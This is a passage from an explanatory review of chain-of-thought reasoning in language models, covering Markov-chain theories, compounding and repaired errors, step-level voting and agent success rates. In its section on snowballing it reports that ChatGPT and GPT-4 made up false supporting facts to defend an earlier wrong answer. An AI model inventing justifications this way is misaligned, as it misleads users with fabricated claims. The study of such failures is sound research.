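The error from not knowing the task then shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\lambda n}$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ measures how well a single example separates the right task from the wrong ones. With $\lambda=0.5$, each new example multiplies the bound by about 0.61, and five examples multiply it by about 0.08. Any error from imperfect pretraining remains, however many examples the prompt contains.

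In this theory, examples with steps are on average at least as good as examples with only answers, because they carry more information about the task. They can still do worse on a particular task if the steps are uninformative. Hu and colleagues tested this with sums of city names, in which each city stands for its longitude, so that Paris + Beijing = 2 + 116 = 118. GPT-4 scored 59.5% when given ten examples with only answers and 81.5% when the examples also showed the longitudes. When the steps instead gave true but irrelevant facts about the cities' populations, it scored 2.5%.

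The theory treats the examples as independent draws, so their order should not matter. Hu and colleagues discuss a 2024 study by Falck and colleagues, who found that models such as GPT-3.5 violated a condition that any Bayesian predictor making this assumption must meet. Hu and colleagues reply that the theorem concerns models trained on data from the assumed process, which may not be true of commercial models. If so, the finding does not contradict the theorem, but it remains unclear how closely the theorem describes the models people use.

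### Easy steps and rare leaps

*Metastable Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each state is a single assertion, such as an equation or a sentence, and that the next assertion depends only on the present one. The assertions form clusters. Steps within a cluster are easy, like rearranging an equation, while steps between clusters are hard, like applying the right theorem, and each has a small probability of around $\varepsilon$. The process is therefore metastable, meaning that it stays in one cluster for a long time and then suddenly moves to another.

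With $K$ clusters of about $M$ assertions each, the expected number of steps to reach the goal is, up to constant and logarithmic factors,

$$\frac{KM}{\varepsilon}.$$

The chain spends about $1/M$ of its time at an assertion from which it can leave the cluster, and leaves from there with probability around $\varepsilon$. Leaving one cluster therefore takes about $M/\varepsilon$ steps, and the chain must do this about $K$ times. With $K=10$ clusters of $M=20$ assertions and $\varepsilon=0.001$, it takes about 20,000 steps to leave each cluster and 200,000 in all.

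In this model, search and training help by making the hard steps more likely. A search procedure runs many chains within a cluster and records the moves that take them out of it. Reinforcement learning can then raise the probability of those moves. Raising the probability of every unlikely step, as a higher temperature does, would not be enough, because clusters also contain unlikely steps that lead nowhere new. A smaller model can learn a compressed version in which each cluster is a single state, and the number of steps it needs is then proportional to $K$, however small $\varepsilon$ was.

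In another task that Kim and colleagues study, the answer depends on which hard steps the chain took, so the current assertion alone does not determine it. Adding a running value to the state and updating it at each hard step restores the Markov property, so whether the steps form a Markov chain depends on how the state is defined. Kim and colleagues also prove that a learner cannot solve this task efficiently by examining only the neighbourhood of one finished chain, because it cannot tell the hard steps from steps that are merely unlikely.

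The results are theorems about an abstract graph, not measurements of a language model. The estimate of $KM/\varepsilon$ steps assumes a chain with no memory, which may try the same useless rearrangement repeatedly, while a language model can read its failed attempts and try something else.

### When every step follows the same rule

In *When does Chain-of-Thought Help*, Wang and colleagues use Markov chains to calculate how many examples a prompt needs. A problem starts in one of $k$ states and passes through $T$ steps. Step $t$ has the transition kernel $P^{(t)}$, and the kernel for the whole journey is the matrix product

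$$Q=P^{(1)}P^{(2)}\cdots P^{(T)}.$$

The model's task is to find the most likely final state for each starting state, and the theory assumes that it does this by counting. If the examples show only the start and the answer, the model counts which final state most often follows each starting state. If they show full chains, it counts which state most often comes next at each step, then joins these most frequent states into a chain. The theory also assumes that this chain ends at the most likely final state, which is not true for every set of kernels.

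Counting identifies the most likely outcome more easily when that outcome is far more likely than the others. The margin of a kernel is the smallest gap, across its rows, between the highest and second-highest probabilities in a row. $\Delta_Q$ is the margin of the whole journey, $\Delta_P$ is the margin of a kernel that all the steps share, and $\Delta$ is the smallest margin at any step when the kernels differ. The three theorems give, up to a constant factor, how many examples are enough for the model to be right about every starting state with probability at least $1-\delta$.

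| What the examples show | Number of examples |
|---|---|
| Start and answer only | $\dfrac{\log(k/\delta)}{\mu_{\min}\Delta_Q^2}$ |
| Full chains, same kernel at every step | $\left(\dfrac{1}{T\pi_{\min}\Delta_P^2\,r}+\dfrac{1}{T\pi_{\min}^2r^2}\right)\log(k/\delta)$ |
| Full chains, different kernels | $\dfrac{\log(Tk/\delta)}{q_{\min}\Delta^2}$ |

The rarest starting state has probability $\mu_{\min}$, the rarest state in the long run has probability $\pi_{\min}$, and the rarest state at any single step has probability $q_{\min}$. The factor $r$ corrects for chains that start far from their long-run distribution, and it approaches 1 as chains get longer.

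The number of direct examples needed depends on how clear the final outcome is. If all the steps follow one rule, which Wang and colleagues call transition alignment, a chain of $T$ steps gives $T$ observations of that rule, so the number of examples needed falls roughly as $1/T$. This reduction disappears if each step has its own rule, because a chain then gives only one observation of each.

Repeated steps also make the final outcome less certain. Suppose there are two states and each step keeps the current state with probability 0.9. The margin is 0.8 after one step but only $0.8^5\approx0.33$ after five. If both states are equally likely at the start, the formula gives 18.6 times the logarithm for direct answers and about 1.4 times for full chains. The theorems omit constants that could change the exact ratio.

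If the rules differ, the margins can favour either method. Wang and colleagues give one pair of matrices for each case. In the first,

$$Q=P^{(1)}P^{(2)}=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.4\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0.3&0.7\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.66&0.34\\0.36&0.64\end{pmatrix}.$$

The top left entry of $Q$, for example, is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66. The smallest margin in $Q$ is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. The smallest margin in either step is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20, so the final outcome is clearer than the least clear step. In the other case,

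$$Q=P^{(1)}P^{(2)}=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.2\\0.8&0.2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.3\\0.3&0.7\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.62&0.38\\0.62&0.38\end{pmatrix}.$$

Now the final margin is 0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24, while the smallest margin in a step is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.40.

The margins are only part of the formulas. If both starting states are equally likely, the rest can be worked out too:

| | First pair | Second pair |
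|---|---|---|
| Margin of the whole journey, $\Delta_Q$ | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Smallest margin at a step, $\Delta$ | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Rarest starting state, $\mu_{\min}$ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rarest state at any step, $q_{\min}$ | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Direct answers, $1/(\mu_{\min}\Delta_Q^2)$ | 25.5 | 34.7 |
| Full chains, $1/(q_{\min}\Delta^2)$ | 71.4 | 31.3 |

By this measure, full chains need nearly three times as many examples as direct answers with the first pair. With the second pair, their larger margin saves almost nothing, because the first step leads to the second state only 20% of the time and few examples show what happens from there. At $k=2$ and $\delta=0.05$, the extra $T$ inside the logarithm raises the figure for full chains by about a fifth, to slightly more than the figure for direct answers.

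Wang and colleagues tested the predictions with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on problems made of two random steps, such as adding 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise subtracting 2. Examples with full chains helped more when both steps followed the same rule, and their advantage grew when the steps were noisier. The results were similar for additions that wrap around at a fixed number, and when a small Llama model had to find, for example, the third-largest city in the second-largest state, with size measured by population or by area. These tests mostly had two steps, so they could show that a shared rule helps, but not that the number of examples needed keeps falling as $1/T$ in longer chains.

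The assumption that a model learns its steps by counting them in the prompt is doubtful for the problems that made chain-of-thought prompting well known. Such a model should copy bad steps, but the model in the 2022 experiment with spoiled solutions did not. It could already add and subtract. The theory fits better when the prompt introduces a rule that is new to the model, as in the artificial tests.

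### Taking the earlier text away

Yang, Liao and Fan (2024), in *Markov Chain of Thought for Efficient Mathematical Reasoning*, trained models to work from a short state. The model reads a question, carries out one step using text and Python code, and writes a simpler question that has the same answer. The software then deletes everything except the new question. The apple problem might become "A cafeteria has 3 apples and buys 6 more. How many does it have?" The model has to choose each step $s_t$ from the current question $q_t$ alone.

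GPT-4 wrote the training data by producing a reduced question after each step of an existing solution. Another model then tried to solve each reduced question several times, and the question was kept if at least one attempt reached the original answer. The training therefore used only problems for which a short state had been found. These are the percentages of correct answers for models that kept the full history and models that carried only the reduced question forward. MATH is a set of competition problems.

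| Base model | GSM8K, full history | GSM8K, reduced question | MATH, full history | MATH, reduced question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 77.3 | 78.8 | 54.9 | 55.8 |
| Llemma 7B | 67.1 | 69.3 | 46.0 | 48.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 73.4 | 76.9 | 45.1 | 47.4 |

The models with short memories did slightly better, but they had also trained on extra chains generated by an earlier version. Before that extra training, the DeepSeekMath version scored 77.1% on GSM8K and 53.5% on MATH, slightly below the model with the full history. Discarding the history therefore probably did not improve the reasoning, but it reduced accuracy very little. It also greatly reduced the number of tokens to process. By the eighth step, the full-history model processed an average of 2,381 tokens, while the short-memory model's average never exceeded about 455.

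A mistake in a reduced question is dangerous because the model can no longer check it against the original. Yang and colleagues list this as a limitation, but in their experiments, models that kept the full history did not correct more errors than models that saw only the reduced question. The reduced questions could also include a note about an earlier mistake.

*The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025) tested much longer chains without asking for a summary. The model writes up to 8,000 tokens, and the software then starts a new text containing the question, roughly the first hundred tokens of the original chain, and the last 4,000 tokens of the previous chunk. The software also clears the stored internal vectors, so the deleted text can affect what follows only through the words carried over. After the first chunk, the model can write up to four more of 4,000 new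 tokens each, for a limit of 24,000.

After reinforcement learning under these conditions, a 1.5-billion-parameter model matched or outperformed one that could read its whole chain of up to 24,000 tokens. The tests covered contest mathematics, science and programming. A model limited to 8,000 tokens in total scored 5.5 percentage points lower, so the later chunks helped. Chunks of 4,000 tokens lowered accuracy slightly. With chunks of 2,000 tokens, accuracy stayed lower throughout training, although the model still improved on its starting point.

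Larger models could work this way without being trained to. Aghajohari and colleagues tested OpenAI's open 120-billion-parameter model, GPT-OSS, and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Both kept most or all of their accuracy with chunks of 16,000 tokens but were less accurate with chunks of 8,000. On a set of graduate-level science questions, with answers chosen by majority vote over several chains, GPT-OSS answered 161 correctly in chunks and 159 with its full history. Qwen3 answered 138 correctly either way.

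The researchers also looked for a task on which the method would fail, and chose crosswords because the model has to remember the words it has already found. On 7 by 7 grids, the models did about as well when reasoning in chunks as with the full text. They did worse on 14 by 14 grids, where the information the model needed could exceed what fit in the text it carried forward.

A carry-over of 4,000 tokens is a short state only compared with the whole chain. The researchers estimate that 8,000 tokens fill nearly 20 textbook pages, so the model keeps about ten. The experiment shows that the model can continue without its more distant reasoning, but not that each sentence depends only on the one before. Methods such as InftyThink, which replace the earlier reasoning with a summary, are a stricter test. *InftyThink+* (2026) compares the two designs and describes chunked reasoning as a way to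 separate the depth of reasoning from the length of the context.

In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write a chain of thought and then predict the answer from it without access to the question. Any information about the question therefore has to pass through the chain. The method makes the text sufficient for predicting the answer, but the state is the entire chain, so it leaves open whether a later step needs all the earlier ones.

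### Patterns from the training data

If chains consist of familiar local moves, they may fail when a problem calls for unfamiliar ones. Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* that chains of thought mostly reproduce patterns from the training distribution. They trained small transformers from scratch to transform strings of letters step by step, so they knew exactly what was in the training data. Accuracy was high on problems like those in training but fell sharply when the test used new combinations of transformations, different lengths or a different format. The models still wrote fluent steps in these cases.

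Training a model from scratch makes the comparison clean, because nobody can be sure what data a commercial model was trained on. But it also limits the conclusion. Training a small network on only a few operations on letters does little to favor learning a general procedure, so the network's failures do not show what models trained on a large part of the world's text cannot do.

Prystawski and colleagues' transformers were also small and trained from scratch, yet they accurately related variables that had never appeared together in training. Their training texts covered overlapping groups of variables in random order, which gave the models practice at moving from almost any variable to its neighbours. Small models can evidently go beyond the combinations they have seen if the training data teaches them links they can join in new ways.

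Length is a similar case. Aghajohari and colleagues trained a model in chunks, with a limit of 24,000 tokens, and it kept improving when they let it continue to 128,000. It took as many as 140,000 tokens to solve some contest problems. Models trained in the ordinary way stopped improving at about their training limit. The total length was new to the chunk-trained model, but each chunk was the same size as in training. This supports part of Zhao and colleagues' argument, since the model did well where its immediate situation was familiar. It also shows that a model can go through a series of familiar situations to produce a chain far longer than any in training.

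The same process may therefore be both "pattern matching" and "reasoning". A student who carries a digit in a new sum also applies a familiar pattern. It is more useful to ask how general the learned pattern is. A drop in accuracy on new problems shows this only for the model and the change that the researchers tested.

### What a simple chain leaves out

Researchers can also sort the sentences of real chains into types and count how often one type follows another. This always produces a table of transition probabilities, whether or not the process is Markov. Suppose the types are "calculate", "check" and "answer". A model that finds an error when checking will probably calculate again, and one that finds none will probably answer. The label "check" covers both cases, so the next type also depends on whether the earlier calculation was right. Kim and colleagues make a related point about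 their own model, in which single assertions form a Markov chain but the moves between clusters generally have no unique description as one. A fair test would measure whether knowing the earlier types improves predictions on chains that were not used in the fit.

Several of the theories also assume that the probabilities of moving from one state to another stay the same throughout the chain. This is true of Kim and colleagues' model and of the case where Wang and colleagues find that chains save the most examples. But a language model may continue from the same sentence differently near the start of a chain, when there is still room to explore, than near the end. The state could be expanded to include the position, the failed attempts and the plan, but each addition makes it less like a short summary and more like the whole text.

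The chunk experiment offers slight evidence that plans matter in this way. Aghajohari and colleagues copied the first hundred tokens into every later chunk because those tokens might contain a plan, which could guide a step tens of thousands of tokens later. If each step depended only on its immediate neighbours, such a plan would not help.

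## How errors spread or get repaired along a chain

The text a model generates becomes part of its input, including any mistakes, such as the wrong plus sign in the apple problem. A chain of thousands of tokens has thousands of places where a mistake can occur, and according to a well-known argument, long chains are therefore bound to fail.

### The compounding-error argument

The computer scientist Yann LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, put the argument on a single slide. Suppose that each new token has a probability $e$ of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability

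$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^n.$$

The same formula applies to steps if $e$ is the error rate per step. With $e=0.01$, a chain of 100 steps succeeds with probability $0.99^{100}\approx0.37$, and a chain of 1,000 steps with probability of about 0.00004. LeCun concluded that such models are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but lists three assumptions behind it: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error. The trade publication PPC Land reported that LeCun's slides for a September 2025 seminar included the words "assuming independence of errors".

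The formula can also support optimism. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve it for the length $H$ at which a model with step accuracy $p$ still succeeds with probability $s$:

$$H=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

A model with a step accuracy of 99% has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. If its step accuracy rose to 99.9%, it would have the same chance of completing a 693-step task. The length of task it could complete would grow tenfold, though a test of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point.

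*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that the formula fails because steps differ in difficulty. It cites a finding that only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend much on distant context, and suggests that a few key tokens determine whether a long text stays coherent. This argument works only if longer texts add few key tokens, because concentrating the errors does not by itself make a text more likely to succeed. If all the errors fall on 9 tokens out of 100 and the average error rate is still 0.01, each of the 9 is wrong 11% of the time, and the whole text succeeds with probability 0.35, slightly less than the 0.37 when errors are spread evenly.

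Differences in error rate between problems have a larger effect. Suppose a model makes no errors on half of its problems and errs on 2% of steps on the other half. The average error rate is still 1%, but the model completes 100 steps without an error on 57% of problems, instead of the 37% expected if every problem had a 1% error rate. It completes 1,000 steps without an error on about 50%.

By the chain rule of probability, the chance of a flawless chain depends only on the error rate at each step when all earlier steps were correct. This holds even if errors at different steps are not independent. What a model does after a mistake therefore doesn't affect the chance of a flawless chain, but it does affect how badly a flawed chain goes wrong and whether it can still reach the right answer.

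### One error leading to another

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, studied what happens after a model starts with a wrong answer. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions that are hard to answer in one forward pass: whether a number is prime, whether a US senator from a given state attended a given college, and whether a series of flights connects two cities. More than 95% of the time, the models gave "Yes" or "No" as the first token and then explained the answer. ChatGPT answered about 40% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 about 17%.

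When ChatGPT and GPT-4 began an answer with the wrong word, they made up facts to support it. GPT-4 wrote that 9677 is not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677, but in a separate session it answered that 13 is not a factor. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims when they were presented in isolation, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Zhang and colleagues call this snowballing, meaning that the model makes a mistake because of an earlier one, not because it lacks the knowledge. The percentages cover only false claims, so a general tendency to answer "no" would also have raised them.

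Adding "Let's think step by step" eliminated errors on the senator questions and cut the error rate to at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights. Snowballing still occurred inside the chains. In one, ChatGPT wrote that a city had three outgoing flights when it had two, then invented a third flight to complete the list. About 95% of the answers GPT-4 still got wrong contained a claim that it rejected when asked about it separately. Raising the temperature made little difference.

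Sinha and colleagues looked for the same effect in a task that needs almost no knowledge or planning. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired five-letter words with integers from −99 to 99. At each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running sum, without writing out any working. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

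The researchers also scored each turn separately, counting it as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong. Accuracy still fell over successive turns. To find out why, they replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, some of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the whole history was correct, very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3 remained nearly perfect, but they became less accurate as the history contained more errors. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because models are trained to predict likely continuations, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with more errors.

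Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. They wrote new reasoning at each turn without referring to their earlier answers, and the software removed the reasoning from previous turns. The result shows that these models could resist errors in earlier answers, but it does not test errors earlier in the same chain of thought. Neither ordinary chain-of-thought prompting nor asking models to check their answers removed self-conditioning, but deleting the earlier history reduced it.

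A simple equation can represent this kind of growth. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), the error rate at step $t$ is a base rate $\bar q$ plus a constant $c$ times the expected number of earlier errors, which gives

$$q_t\approx\bar q\,(1+c)^{t-1}.$$

With a base rate of 0.001 and $c=0.02$, the error rate reaches 0.007 by step 100. The paper offers the equation as an intuition and does not fit it to data. The equation also has no term for repair.

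### Noticing and undoing errors

Models sometimes correct themselves, as DeepSeek's R1-Zero did when it rechecked earlier steps. Researchers at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, read transcripts of failed attempts for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and found that newer models were much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating actions that had not worked.

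Miranda proposes to represent recovery as a Markov chain with two states, "on track" and "off track". Suppose a model that is on track goes wrong with probability $e=0.01$ at each step, and one that is off track gets back with probability $r=0.1$. If $c_t$ is the probability of being on track after $t$ steps, then

$$c_{t+1}=(1-e)\,c_t+r\,(1-c_t).$$

Starting from a correct state, the solution is

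$$c_t=\frac{r}{e+r}+\frac{e}{e+r}(1-e-r)^t.$$

The last term shrinks by 11% at each step, so the probability settles at $0.1/0.11\approx0.91$.

| Steps | On track, no repair | On track, with repair |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.91 |

The middle column also gives the chance that the chain has never contained an error, which is the same with or without repair. After 100 steps with repair, most chains are correct even though most have contained at least one error. A chain that has repaired its errors can pass a task that checks only the final answer, but it fails one that requires every line to be correct.

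The result depends heavily on the repair rate. If snowballing reduced it from 0.1 to 0.001, the model would be on track only 9% of the time in the long run. Some errors may also be impossible to undo, such as deleting a file that has no copy. If one step in 10,000 caused such an error, the probability of success would again fall towards zero, but would take about 6,900 steps to halve.

LeCun's definition can allow for repair. If a correct answer may include a mistake and its correction, then text with a corrected mistake can stay within the set of correct answers, and $e$ includes only the errors from which the model never recovers. That rate could be far below the rate of visible mistakes. Miranda suggests testing both models against real success rates but reports no data, so the numbers in the table are only an illustration.

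A model's internal vectors can show signs of an error that the model does not repair. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a classifier using these vectors from the first step correctly distinguished a chain that would succeed from one that would fail in about 79% of pairs. The models still went on to write more incorrect steps.

### Puzzles with thousands of moves

LeCun's slide cited a 2023 paper by Dziri and colleagues on how errors accumulate in compositional tasks, which require a model to combine many small operations. That work predates reasoning models. In 2025, Shojaee and colleagues tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made longer without changing their rules, and argued that such models give only an "illusion of thinking".

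One of the puzzles was the Towers of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With $D$ disks, the shortest solution takes $2^D-1$ moves. According to the summary in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), reasoning models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but beyond that their success rate dropped to zero.

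That drop looks like a sudden loss of ability, but a constant error rate also produces a steep fall, because every extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. LeCun's formula gives these chances of a flawless solution:

| Disks | Moves | 1% error per move | 0.1% error per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 63 | 0.53 | 0.94 |
| 8 | 255 | 0.08 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.00003 | 0.36 |

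Sinha and colleagues make the related criticism that the models in Shojaee and colleagues' tests seem to have had the right plan but made errors carrying it out, since they followed it correctly for many moves before failing. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) likewise distinguishes compounding errors in carrying out a plan from a failure to learn a good plan. Meyerson and colleagues discuss another objection, that a model could write a short program to solve the puzzle.

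The length of the required output cannot fully explain failures on the Hanoi test, because a model can still fail when asked for the moves in smaller portions. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated the test with three to ten disks, ten times for each size, and had the model write a fixed number of moves at each stage. When a puzzle was beyond its ability, the model failed at an early stage and used fewer tokens.

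Models can carry out many more operations when they reason in writing. Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list of words, given all at once, whose values a model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written steps, even the largest models they tested handled no more than six words. With reasoning, DeepSeek R1 handled more than 100, Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, Grok 4 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176.

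If GPT-5's errors were independent and impossible to repair, its result would imply an error rate of about 1 in 10,000 per addition. At LeCun's illustrative error rate of 1%, the chance of completing 2,176 additions without an error would be less than one in a billion. The formula can still hold with a much smaller $e$, but the result weakens the claim that only a major redesign can help. Because the additions can be done in any order, the test measures how much work these 2025 models could do reliably, not how many dependent steps they could take.

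### Voting at every step

Another way to reduce errors is to repeat each step. If three independent attempts at a step each fail with probability 0.01 and the majority decides, the result is wrong only when at least two attempts fail. Assuming that the failed attempts agree, the probability is

$$3(0.01)^2(0.99)+(0.01)^3\approx0.0003.$$

Over 100 steps, the chance of success rises from 0.37 to about 0.97. Voting over whole chains cannot produce this gain, because an error at any step can spoil a chain before the vote. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting over complete outputs only slightly increased the number of additions a model could perform.

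Meyerson and colleagues used step-level voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their software split the task into single moves. For each one, it gave a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 mini, a description of the overall strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, which the software passed to the next call. The calls left out the earlier history, so old text could not distract the model.

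The software did not use a fixed majority of three. It kept asking for answers to the same step until one answer was $k$ votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability $p$ and all its wrong answers agree, which is the worst case, the chance of choosing correctly is

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, a lead of two votes gives about a 35% chance of completing all the moves without an error, while a lead of three gives 99.9%. The team used a lead of three, and the system completed every move correctly. In theory, the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so total compute grows slightly faster than the number of steps. If each call covers several steps, compute grows exponentially with the number of steps per call, because two long answers rarely match exactly.

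Voting fails when the attempts make the same mistake. Suppose that the model makes the same mistake on every attempt at 0.2% of steps, and that independent errors on the remaining steps bring the average error rate to 1%. A majority vote of three then lowers the error rate only to about 0.22%, and the chance of completing 100 steps correctly is 0.80, compared with 0.97 if all errors were independent. If every error were repeated on every attempt, voting would have no effect.

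Meyerson and colleagues found some of these shared errors. The error rate rose sharply, to about 10%, when a response exceeded roughly 700 tokens, and badly formatted responses were also less reliable. The software therefore discarded any response that was too long or badly formatted and asked the model again. This lowered the average error rate only slightly, but it greatly reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong, although one step still needed 18 rounds of voting.

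The run shows that a small model can take part in a million-step process with no errors in the final result, but not that one chain of thought could do the same, because ordinary software controlled the process and corrected the errors. The researchers also supplied the strategy and knew in advance how to divide the task. Many problems have no obvious list of small steps that can each be decided by a vote among separate attempts.

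### Inferring which steps are wrong

When nobody can check a step directly, its correctness is another latent variable. *Probabilistic Chain-of-Thought*, by Saravanakumar, Wesenie and colleagues, uses a hidden Markov model, which is a Markov chain of unobserved states with a noisy observation of each. The states here are "correct" and "wrong", and the observations are confidence scores for the steps.

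An invented example shows how this works. Suppose the first step is correct with probability 0.9, and each later step has a 0.9 chance of having the same status as the one before. A correct step receives a high score 80% of the time and a wrong one 40% of the time. If the first step receives a low score, the probability that it is correct falls to

$$\frac{0.9\times0.2}{0.9\times0.2+0.1\times0.6}=0.75.$$

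If the second step then scores high, it is correct with probability 0.82. That probability would have been 0.92 if the first step had also scored high, so doubt about an early step lowers confidence in the next one even when the next one looks good. The second step's high score also raises the probability that the first step is correct, from 0.75 to 0.84. The forward-backward algorithm makes both kinds of adjustment along a chain of any length.

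Saravanakumar and colleagues use these probabilities to decide when the model should reconsider its work. On GSM8K and MATH, the method reduced calibration error (the mismatch between confidence and accuracy) by 76% compared with the best simpler method. Accuracy rose by 14.7 percentage points with twice the token budget.

These results suggest that the dependence between steps helps find errors, but they do not establish that correctness is a two-state Markov chain. In such a chain, accuracy at each step would depend only on whether the previous step was right, but in Sinha and colleagues' experiment it depended on the share of errors in the entire history.

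### Success on longer tasks

Researchers have applied the same mathematics to AI agents, which are language models that use tools to complete tasks over many turns. METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that agents fail at a constant rate for each minute of human work. This failure rate, among attempts that have not yet failed, is called the hazard. If it is constant, success declines like a radioactive substance with half-life $T_{50}$:

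$$S(t)=2^{-t/T_{50}}.$$

If the hazard is constant, an agent that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks would succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon would be 0.32 times its 50% horizon. METR estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But METR's paper found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while a constant hazard would make them only about three times shorter.

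In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, abandoned the constant rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard change over time:

$$S(t)=e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}.$$

The hazard is constant when $k=1$, falls over time when $k<1$ and rises when $k>1$. Hamilton estimated $k$ at around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. With $k=0.6$, the 80% horizon is about 0.15 times the 50% horizon, so agents are less reliable on short tasks, and more reliable on very long ones, than Ord's earlier model implied. METR's curve fitted slightly better still, and the two curves' estimates of the 99% horizon differed by a factor of 20.

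Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that such curves cannot be used to tell whether the hazard falls during a task. If some tasks are easier than others, the successes on long tasks come mostly from the easier ones, and the combined curve flattens even if every task has a constant or rising hazard. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

Repeated attempts at the same task can help separate the explanations. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on tasks of a certain length. If every attempt is an independent coin toss, two attempts at the same task will both succeed 25% of the time. If the agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, both attempts will succeed 50% of the time. Zhao applied this idea to METR's data and found no evidence of a falling hazard. For several of the leading models, the estimates pointed to a rising one. The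 newer of the two data releases included ten models with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes, well above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes.

Even this analysis assumes that the first part of a long task is as hard as a short task on its own. Zhao tested this assumption with chains of calculations. Each step multiplied the previous result by one given number and added another. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 attempted 100 such problems, eight times each in a 24-step version and eight times each in a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. The model got all of the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when another 24 steps followed.

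The difference was larger for gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's open 20-billion-parameter model, whose share of attempts with the first 48 steps correct was 31.5 percentage points lower when the task had 96 steps than when it had 48. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, even though these added only 144 tokens for Qwen3. So $e$ in LeCun's formula would have to change with $n$, at least for these models on this task.

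When Zhao gave Qwen3 the correct result of step 24 and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a new task, the model's error rates fell back to about the level of the first 24 steps in a short task. The shorter prompt and the absence of the earlier reasoning could each have contributed, and the experiment could not separate their effects. Using this method on a real problem would require a way to verify the intermediate result.

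## Which steps determine the answer

One step in a chain may determine the answer, while others could vary widely without changing it. An average error rate doesn't capture this difference. Researchers measure it by resampling, which means cutting a chain at some point and having the model continue it many times.

### Cutting and resampling

To measure the influence of step $k$, a researcher takes a finished chain, cuts it just after that step, and has the model write perhaps 100 continuations. The answers form one distribution. The researcher then cuts the chain just before step $k$ and samples another 100 continuations, each with its own version of the step, and discards those whose version means the same as the original. The answers from the rest form a second distribution, and the distance between the two distributions is the influence of the step.

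Two measures of distance are common. If $q$ is the distribution of answers with the original step and $p$ is the distribution with a different one, the total variation distance and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence are

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_a|p(a)-q(a)|,\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

Both are zero when the distributions are the same. The total variation distance never exceeds 1, while the KL divergence has no upper limit.

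Take the line "23 − 20 = 3" in the apple problem, with invented counts:

| Continuations | Number | Answer is 9 | Any other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original step kept | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| New step, same meaning | 80 | 76 | 4 |
| New step, different meaning | 20 | 2 | 18 |

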